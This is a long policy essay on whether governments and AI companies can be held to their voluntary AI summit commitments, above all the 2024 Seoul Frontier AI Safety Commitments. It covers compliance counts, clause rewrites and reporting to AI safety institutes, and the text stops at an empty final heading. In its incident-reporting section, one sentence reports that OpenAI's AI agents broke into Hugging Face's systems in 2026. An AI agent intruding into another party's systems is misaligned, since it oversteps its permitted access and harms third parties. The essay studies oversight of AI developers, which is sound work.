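# Proposals to Hold Signatories to Their AI Summit Commitments

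## What the summits have asked of companies and governments

Since November 2023, governments and AI companies have met at four international AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. A fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. At each summit so far, governments have signed a joint declaration or statement, and companies have made promises of their own, above all in Seoul. These commitments are all voluntary. A signatory (a government or company that has put its name to a summit text) breaks no law merely by ignoring what it signed, and no summit has set a consequence for doing so.

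### The four summits in outline

The United Kingdom called the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023, to discuss "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the declaration that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the signatories only "encourage" developers to be transparent and accountable about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists more concrete results: a scientific report on AI risk under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a British AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and an undertaking by the companies present to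 let outsiders test their next models. Four developers had agreed to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give the institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Several participants at Bletchley had already suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and the British chair put the idea on a list for later summits.

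The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21–22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and stated their ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China took part in the talks but signed neither text. Governments set themselves one task with a date. In the ministerial statement, which the Australian government reproduced with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier models become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this more firmly as an agreement "to develop shared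 risk thresholds", although ministers had signed only an ambition to have proposals ready for consideration. The summit also produced a set of company promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

France gave the third summit, the AI Action Summit of 10–11 February 2025, a much wider agenda, including public-interest AI, energy use and the labour market. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the closing statement, but the United States and the UK did not. Founding members launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories "note" the promises from the earlier summits in half a sentence of the statement, as published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

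India's AI Impact Summit of February 2026 was the first in the series held in a country of the Global South, and its theme was spreading useful AI to people who do not yet have it. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at about 600,000. When the summit's declaration came out, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Three more countries joined within days (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The declaration does not mention the Seoul commitments (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Thirteen developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to publish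 anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Neither promise concerns severe risk, so the Seoul text is still the only one from the series in which companies promised that, under some conditions, they would not build or release a model.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine from the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered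 the absence of other Chinese firms a substantial limitation. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

The commitments, archived in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), consist of an opening passage and eight numbered clauses under three "outcomes". The only deadline is in the opening passage, where the companies commit to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. A safety framework sets out how a company measures severe risks from its models and what it will do about them.

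Outcome 1, on managing risk, takes up the first five clauses.

Under **Clause I**, a company must assess risk throughout a model's life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations. The duty never ends, because it applies to every new model, and the company decides how much assessment is enough.

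Under Clause II, the most original part of the text, each company commits to set risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also commits to explain how it chose them, give specific examples of situations that would exceed them, and monitor how close its models come. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (Brookings, 2024) found no equivalent in the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies, or in the international code of conduct for AI developers. It judged the Seoul text less specific overall than either of these, citing their provisions on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), watermarking and transparency reports. This is slightly harsh, since the Seoul signatories did affirm red-teaming and ways for users to recognise AI-generated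 content, but they did so in a single sentence about existing best practice, with no detail on how to do any of it.

Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could set very different ones and both keep the promise. The government of the country where a company has its headquarters may offer input where appropriate. Under a closing definition, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the definition does not name anyone to do so.

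**Clause III** asks the company to explain how it will find and apply safeguards to keep risks within its thresholds. The examples are changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model.

**Clause IV** covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The company sets out in advance the process it will follow, and continues development or deployment only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can bring the risk below that level. Ministers and newspapers focused mostly on this sentence in May 2024. The promise is serious, but it takes effect only if the company itself judges that its model is too risky.

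Clauses II, III and IV all call for something in writing, most naturally in the safety framework. The Paris deadline therefore applies to them too, and outsiders can at least check whether a document exists and covers these points. **Clause V** asks only that companies keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four clauses and take account of emerging best practice and standards. This is also a continuing duty, and the clause sets no amount to invest and no measure of progress.

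Outcome 2 has the word "accountable" in its heading and contains one clause, clause VI. This clause commits a company to adhere to clauses I to V by keeping its internal governance under review and by assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. This is sound management, but it makes employees answerable to the company without specifying whom the company answers to.

Outcome 3 is about openness to outsiders. Under **clause VII**, the company tells the public how it is carrying out the first six clauses, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company makes that judgment itself. It should still share more detailed information with trusted parties such as its home government, again "as appropriate". Under **clause VIII**, it explains how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil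 society and the public take part in assessing its risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. A company that involves none of them could satisfy clause VIII by saying so. Neither clause specifies what form reports should take, who should receive them or how often they should appear, so there is no schedule for sharing information after the first framework is published.

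Under the opening passage, the companies' approaches to all eight clauses "may evolve" because the science is still developing, provided that they publicly explain the changes and their reasons. A company can therefore raise its thresholds and still comply by publishing an explanation. There was a reasonable case for this in 2024, when methods for measuring such risks were immature and a rigid rule might have locked in a bad test. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praised the flexibility. The drawback is that companies can change the standard just when it would begin to constrain them.

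Several clauses give governments a role. They may evaluate models (clause I), advise on thresholds (clause II) and receive information (clause VII), and they are among the outsiders whose involvement companies describe (clause VIII). But the text does not assign anyone, including governments, to decide whether a company has kept its commitments. It contains no penalties, and no procedure for a missed deadline, a framework that omits half the required contents, or a company that releases a model above its own threshold. The four companies that joined three days before the Paris summit had no clear deadline, because the signatories made no provision for latecomers.

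In the Seoul Declaration, the governments' own text from the summit, leaders simply "note" the companies' voluntary commitments. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### The five parts of accountability

Several people who launched the commitments described them as a form of accountability. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, expected them to ensure "transparency and accountability" from the leading companies. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, thought they "hold frontier AI developers accountable". Whether they do depends on the meaning of accountability, which political scientists have defined fairly precisely.

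In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The definition in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* starts earlier, with a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them and impose sanctions if they have not. It also requires both sides to recognise the standards and the judge's authority as legitimate, which matters a good deal when the parties are sovereign states and multinational companies. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the relationship into three steps: giving reasons, debate and judgement, and consequences, which can include rewards as well as punishments.

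Together, these definitions yield five parts: a standard, a report, a judge, a public forum and a consequence. Bovens's forum combines the judge and the public forum, but they are separated here because the summits could have one without the other. An expert body could judge a company's framework and never publish the result, or a summit could let companies describe their progress publicly with nobody present who has the standing to contradict them.

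| Part | What it supplies | In the Seoul text? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A statement of what the signatory must do, clear enough for an outsider to tell whether it has done it | In part: a framework by a set date, but with thresholds of the company's choosing |
| Report | An account by the signatory of what it did | In part: public information with wide exceptions and no schedule |
| Judge | Someone other than the signatory who decides whether it met the standard | No |
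| Public forum | An occasion on which the signatory answers for its record in the open | No: the Paris summit served only as a deadline |
| Consequence | Something that follows from the judgement, good or bad | No |

An accountability mechanism here means a procedure in which a signatory must show what it did, someone judges it, and a consequence can follow. The Seoul commitments provide only the first of these parts. Clause IV, their only provision for stopping anything, covers a model that its own developer has found too dangerous, but not a developer that has broken its promise.

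A defender of the text could answer that this asks too much of a voluntary agreement. Once the frameworks are public, journalists, researchers and customers can compare them, and a thin one may damage a company's reputation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly expected the commitments to "help the public to judge" whether individual companies are doing enough. The Carnegie Endowment saw voluntary commitments as a minimum around which an industry consensus could form, not a replacement for regulation. Without the Seoul text, outside critics would indeed have had no common list of contents to check a framework against. But the pressure depends on critics choosing to act, and the company has no duty to answer them. Bengio, who welcomed the commitments on the day, said in the same statement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

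Proposals now exist for each of the missing or incomplete parts. They call for checkable wording, fixed deadlines, reports to AI safety institutes, peer review by other signatories, a public stocktake at the next summit, and dropping companies from the official list if they fall short. The questions to answer are which of these proposals would work and why two further summits adopted none of them.

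## Deadlines and wording that can be checked

The least ambitious proposal would change only the wording of the commitments signed at the summits. Each commitment would name a product (a document, a test result, a new team), its due date, the party responsible, and a criterion for deciding whether that party has delivered it. This would need no new institution, and no government would have to judge another. It would supply only the standard, which is one of the five parts of accountability, but the other parts depend on it because a judge cannot do much with a promise to assess risks "as appropriate".

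The Seoul summit produced one company promise of roughly this kind, the safety framework due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The text specified what was due, from whom and by when, but not how to judge whether the promise had been met. In the wording that AGORA archived, companies were "to demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development by publishing the framework. A strict reader could read this as requiring a company to show what it has already done, while a lenient one could accept any document with the right title. The signatories also left open whether a draft would count and which risks are severe enough to include.

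### Who met the Paris deadline

The best-known assessment came from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that follows AI companies' conduct. Nine days after the deadline, it announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which compares each company's policy with the separate components of the promise. The group also grades the policies, partly on the quality of the text and partly, where there is evidence, on whether the company follows it. The grades are one group's opinion. By the group's count, six of the original 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among those that had missed at least one component. The count has been repeated more widely than the grades, including in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies.

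METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, checked only whether companies had published such a policy at all. Its latest full count, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), lists twelve that had: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Eight of the 20 signatories at that time were missing from the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

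The counts of six compliant companies and twelve published frameworks are consistent. Magic and Nvidia, two of the twelve, joined only in February 2025. Without them, METR's list has ten of the original 16 companies, the same number that the Midas Project judged fully or partly compliant. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a document has to contain, and METR's breakdown of the twelve policies shows how much the results depend on that.

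| What counts as keeping the promise | Companies | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Every component met around the Paris deadline | 6 of 16 | The Midas Project |
| Any framework published by December 2025, original signatories only | 10 of 16 | Derived from METR's list |
| Any framework published by December 2025 | 12 of 20 | METR |
| A framework with capability thresholds | 9 of 20 | METR |
| A framework with capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 of 20 | Derived from METR's breakdown |

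The test in the last row comes closest to what the companies signed, since they promised both to set thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft pass it. The Midas Project also found six companies fully compliant, but they cannot be the same six because it faulted Meta, so careful readers can disagree about which companies kept the same promise even when their totals match.

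Observers can also disagree about whether a company met the deadline. xAI published a draft by the Paris date but the finished version only in August 2025, so it was either on time or six months late, depending on whether a draft counts.

Signatories promised a framework "focused on severe risks", but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes Cohere's and Nvidia's documents as more concerned with risks in particular domains than with catastrophe. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These risks are serious but probably not what the drafters had in mind, and the commitment text gives no definition that would exclude them.

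Some frameworks also contain conditions that weaken their promises. In the version it published shortly before Paris, Meta promised to protect its models from theft insofar as this was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google has a point, since one developer's restraint achieves little if its rivals show none. But a promise with such a condition is much closer to a statement of intent, and in a tally of published documents it counts as full compliance.

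Three of the policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would probably have existed without the deadline, since companies had begun publishing such documents in September 2023, before any summit. The Seoul promise can therefore account for the policies of at most seven of the ten original signatories on METR's list. Several companies issued or revised their frameworks in the days just before the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Although it carried no penalty, the deadline seems to have prompted action from some companies that already had reasons to look responsible, but to have had no effect on about a third of the original signatories.

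Later counts will be weaker evidence of the Seoul commitments' effect, because a California statute and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for similar documents.

### The ministers' pledge on thresholds

The Seoul ministers had the same deadline for their own "ambition", which was to produce proposals on severe-risk thresholds. The company commitments lacked common thresholds, so this was arguably the most useful task anyone took on at Seoul.

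The ministers' task was due at the Paris summit, but it was not on the official agenda, and the closing statement contains neither thresholds nor proposals for any. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations had to arrange their own sessions on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

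The wording made the ambition easy to drop. It called for "proposals", which could mean a technical annex or a paragraph. It made everyone responsible, without naming a lead country or a secretariat. Because it was only an ambition, nobody could be accused of breaking it. Interpretations also varied. The British government had announced shared thresholds, whereas the law firm Freshfields listed only an agreement "to work together to identify thresholds".

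The two Seoul promises can be compared because they had the same deadline. Ten companies eventually published something, but the ministers published nothing. This is only weak evidence that naming each party separately matters more than naming a date, because much else differed. A company can write its own framework alone, whereas 27 governments had to agree, and several of them had changed leaders or priorities by February 2025. These difficulties are also a reason to word a promise that depends on 28 parties more carefully, so that one of them is responsible for drafting what was promised.

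### What happened to the White House commitments

A larger test of loosely worded promises comes from the United States. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper for the AIES conference on AI and ethics. They broke each commitment into indicators that a reader could check against public documents, then gave each company a percentage for what it had disclosed.

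OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues measured disclosure, so that zero does not show how well the companies protected their weights. The companies had promised to invest in protecting them, but the promise set no amount or standard and did not require them to tell anyone what they had done. A company with excellent security that said nothing about it would score the same as one that left its servers open. For most of the commitments, outsiders could measure only disclosure. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that governments specify commitments more fully, take account of companies' different positions in the AI supply chain, and have companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

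The point about supply chains also applies to the summits. The White House signatories included developers of large models, the chipmaker Nvidia, and firms that mostly build on other companies' systems, and a single text fits such a varied group badly. The Seoul list has a milder version of the same problem, since Samsung and OpenAI signed the same text.

### Rewriting one clause

Clause I of the Seoul commitments, the duty to assess a model's risks, shows what better wording would look like. At present a company need not publish its assessment. Here is a version that two strangers with an internet connection could apply and reach the same answer:

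> Each signatory will publish a risk report on each new model on its own website, under the name of the executive responsible, by midnight GMT on the day it first offers the model to anyone outside the company. The report will state, for every risk threshold in the signatory's safety framework, which tests the company ran and when, the results, and whether the model exceeded the threshold. It will name each outside evaluator that tested the model, or state that there was none. If the company withholds a result for security reasons, it will mark the gap and give the reason. A "new model" is one with a name or version number that the company has not used before. The signatory breaks this promise if the report is missing at the deadline or lacks an entry for any threshold.

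Suppose a company releases a model on Monday and publishes its report on Thursday. Under the present clause, it can say it assessed the risks privately before the release, and nobody outside the company can disprove this. The new clause makes the report due by the release, so the company would have broken its promise by three days, whatever its reasons. The deadline is tied to each model's release because companies keep releasing new models, and a fixed date would expire after the first.

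The rewrite has drawbacks. The Seoul clause covers a model's whole life, including training, whereas the new version leaves out models that a company uses only internally. A company could also avoid a report by replacing a model but keeping the model's name. The wording works only for companies that have thresholds, and by METR's count most signatories had none in December 2025. A company that sets fewer thresholds also has less to report. Two strangers could agree that a report is complete without knowing whether the tests in it were any good. Judging the tests takes an expert, however the clause is worded. The sensible course is to keep the broad duty and add the checkable one as a minimum.

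Drafters also need to consider who is responsible for a commitment after a signatory changes owners. xAI signed in Seoul as an independent company and has since become part of SpaceX. The Seoul text leaves open whether a new owner inherits the promise, but one added sentence would settle this.

### Two texts from late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, leading AI companies signed two more voluntary texts within six weeks of each other. Neither is part of the summit series, but comparing them shows what deadlines add to a commitment.

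The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI in general) dates from 29 September. Six companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

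- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord was fairly clear from the start about the products and parties involved, but it gave no dates.

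Nine weeks later, on 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed a schedule. The task force had adopted its charter only in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

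The board committee also has a January date, but the wording is softer. According to the White House statement, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by then. The controls are to cover "critical areas", a phrase that Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* has not yet been defined. A reporter can call each company on New Year's Day and ask who its auditor is, but can't check in the same way whether its standards are high enough, because each company sets its own "minimum".

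The other text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. It is broader than the accord and in places more demanding. In the version on the Government of the Netherlands' page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text lists the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork and refers to "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results".

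The declaration sets no dates for its commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence ends with another qualifier, "as appropriate", tied to existing practices and arrangements. On incidents, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the French safety organisation CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth. Sources also disagree about who signed. Stanciuc listed six countries and ten companies, whereas the Dutch government lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

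| Promise | Product | Date | Responsible party | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks (Seoul, 2024) | A safety framework | The Paris summit | Each company | None |
| Ministers' thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | Proposals | The Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU jointly | None |
| White House Accord (2026) | Team, auditor, roadmap, minimum standards, board review | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Each company | Fairly clear for hiring an auditor, absent for the standards |
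| Paris Call (2026) | Common evaluation framework, public repository, shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels | None | Mostly governments, researchers and developers jointly | None |

In early December 2026, none of the accord's dates had arrived, so its main public result was the schedule itself. The Paris Call was four weeks old, which is too soon to expect a repository. A company that has no auditor by January will have missed a deadline that the White House publicly announced. The Paris Call sets no deadline for the repository, so nobody will have missed one if it still does not exist in January, or even a year later.

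Leaders signed the accord without dates, and a smaller body added them later. Summit hosts may find this easier than negotiating deadlines in the last hours before a ceremony, but it requires a body that keeps meeting after the leaders leave, and the summits have none. The Paris Call could take the same approach, since several of its products are concrete enough that a one-page schedule with a named lead for each would make them checkable.

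### Do precise promises age badly or reward box-ticking?

The argument for flexible wording in Seoul was that the science was still immature, and it counts against any precise promise. Benchmark scores are especially likely to go out of date. METR noted that Magic and xAI rely much more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most other companies. A score is easy to check, but as models improve, old tests stop telling them apart, and a precise promise based on those tests becomes meaningless.

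More recent events seem to support this worry. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A defender of flexible wording could say these commitments were too rigid for the conditions of 2026. A less charitable explanation is that pausing had become expensive. Either way, the reviewers could see the retreat because the earlier promises were specific. If a company had promised only to act responsibly, it could have changed course just as sharply and no one could have shown which commitment it had dropped.

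A commitment avoids much of the ageing problem if it is precise about procedure rather than science. The rewritten clause above fixes what a company publishes, when, and under whose name. It contains no benchmark or score, so the company can change its tests as better ones appear. All twelve frameworks on METR's list already provide for updates. A summit text could also require companies to date each revision and keep the previous version online, so that anyone can compare the two.

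The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. METR lists accountability among the elements present in all twelve policies, but defines it as "intentions to implement" internal and external oversight. Every company would pass a checklist based on that definition, so a pass would tell the reader almost nothing. The accord is open to the same problem. A company could meet the deadline in full by hiring an undemanding auditor on 30 December and giving it a narrow brief. Effort also tends to follow whatever people count, so a short list of precise items could draw staff away from risks left off the list.

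Drafters can reduce box-ticking by requiring something closer to the result they want. "Publish the auditor's findings by 30 June" is as easy to check as "hire an auditor by 31 December", but much harder to meet just by signing a contract. The general duties can also stay in the text, so that a company can still be criticised if it does only the countable things. And the boxes are less trivial than the objection implies. Publishing a framework was about the least the Seoul drafters could have asked for, and companies had almost nine months to do it, but by METR's count eight of the 20 signatories still had not done so ten months after the deadline.

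Hosts who insist on stricter wording may get fewer companies to sign. The companies' lawyers notice the difference between "will" and "will aim to", and the board committees in the accord suggest that such differences matter. Yet in Seoul the hosts got OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI to sign a text with a fixed deadline.

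## Reporting to AI safety institutes and other public bodies

Under the rewritten clause I, a company would post its risk reports on its own website, where nobody has a duty to read them. Under proposals for regular reporting, signatories would file reports on a fixed schedule with a public body. That body would make sure each report is complete, publish at least part of it and, in the stronger versions, check whether it is true.

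### Who wants companies to report, and to whom

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has taken the idea furthest. In 2023 it adopted a voluntary code of conduct listing 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. A year later it asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, to work out how to monitor which organisations were applying the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The resulting framework is a questionnaire for companies, and the OECD publishes their answers.

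Under Clause VII of the Seoul commitments, signatories agree to share more detailed information than they make public with their home governments and other trusted parties, but the clause does not name a specific recipient or set a date. Adding both would turn it into a reporting duty. The AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models, are the obvious recipients, but the Seoul text does not assign them this role.

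Researchers have mostly argued for particular kinds of report. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), domain experts rated 27 measures. Incident reports and outside audits before release were among the highest rated, each with more than 60% agreement in all four areas of risk. A case in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), shows that an annual report is no substitute for an incident report. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report such incidents or that anyone independent investigates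 them.

### From filing to publication

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out a complete procedure, shown in the middle column below. The last column shows one way to adapt it for safety institutes, using clause VII's distinction between public and more detailed information.

| Step | OECD procedure | Possible version for the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| What the company files | Answers to every question at least once every 12 months, with a declaration that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge | The same, plus test results for each new model and a prompt report of any serious incident |
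| What stays confidential | Any supporting information that the OECD requests privately | A separate part containing test details, security measures and commercial information |
| Who checks it | OECD staff check that the company is eligible, has answered everything and has supplied working links | Institute staff check completeness, then test selected statements |
| What the public sees | The whole report | The public part, a list of what is missing from it, and the institute's findings |
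| What happens if nothing arrives | The OECD may take the company off its list of participants | The institute publishes the company's name and how late the report is |

The hardest choice is how much to keep confidential. Anyone, including former employees and rivals who know the facts, can compare a public report with what the company does. But companies write public reports with their lawyers and customers in mind, and tend to leave out whatever might embarrass them. A confidential report can include the questions from a dangerous-capability test or describe how a tester got past a safeguard, but outsiders cannot tell whether the institute read the report or found a problem.

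A report with a public part and a confidential part handles sensitive information reasonably well, provided that the company cannot move awkward facts into the confidential part unnoticed. Under clause VII, the company decides what is too sensitive to publish. A better rule would require a public entry for every omission, such as "Results of the fourth biology test sent to the institute on 3 March, withheld for security reasons." Readers would then know that the result exists and who has it, and the institute could object if the reason was poor.

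### What the institutes can do now

The UK opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has been part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026. Its researchers study the risks of advanced models and test some of them before release. In February 2026, the institute had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers have reportedly found several serious vulnerabilities that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, which the developer fixed before launch. The institute offers Inspect, a free software platform for running standard safety tests, so a company and an institute could run the same test and compare their results.

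The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The first change also gave it a new mission, which includes representing American interests abroad and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That mission makes it an awkward recipient for reports that an international summit would then discuss.

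Governments agreed in Seoul to link their institutes in an international network. Its members include the UK, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and the EU. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The members share testing methods and run joint exercises. In a July 2025 exercise, they examined how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks. This is useful preparation for checking company reports, but the network has so far worked on the science of testing, and collecting the reports would be a new task. Some of the institutes are also very small, such as Japan's, which has had about 23 staff.

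*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists a lack of regulatory powers among the features shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes. The EU's AI Office is also a member of the network, but it has the legal power to demand documents and fine companies. The British and American institutes rely largely on companies' agreement for access to unreleased models, and the delays in giving access after Bletchley showed how fragile this arrangement is. Nick Clegg of Meta said at the time that many companies were waiting for the two institutes to settle common rules for testing.

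An institute that relies on companies' agreement for access to their models is in a difficult position if summit hosts ask it to judge the signatories. Suppose it plans to report that a company's account of its tests was misleading. The staff drafting the report know that the company has no legal duty to show the institute its next model. According to Araujo and colleagues, some analysts were already concerned in 2024 that the institutes' productive closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

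Comparisons between companies also become less reliable, because a company that opens its models to testers may receive published criticism, while one that never signs an access agreement receives none and looks better. An institute could correct for this by listing the companies that refused access alongside its findings on the others. Companies that withdraw also lose the chance for expert testers to find a dangerous flaw before the public does. This gives an institute some leverage, but probably less than the company has.

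Reporting to home governments, as clause VII suggests, would also spread the work very unevenly.

| Headquarters | Seoul signatories | Home body in the network |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Nvidia, Magic | CAISSI |
| South Korea | Samsung, Naver | Korean AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | Canadian AI Safety Institute |
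| France | Mistral AI | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | None |
| China | Zhipu.ai, MiniMax, 01.ai | None |

CAISSI would receive more than half of the reports. The British institute would receive none, because no signatory has its headquarters in the UK (Google DeepMind is in London, but the signatory is its American parent). Yet in 2024 the British institute had about £100 million in funding, compared with $10 million for the American one. It would make more sense to let each company report to any institute in the network that has the staff to test its claims. That institute would then send the public part of the report to the others.

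China is a harder case. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found that it lacked strong government links, and they could find little published information about it. The three Chinese signatories would have to send confidential test results either to their own government, whose findings other countries might not trust, or to an institute in a network that includes the United States. American companies would similarly object to any arrangement that gave the Chinese government their files. All 20 signatories could file a public report on equal terms, so summit organizers who want to keep China involved have a strong reason to make as much of the reporting public as they can.

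### What the Hiroshima reports have produced

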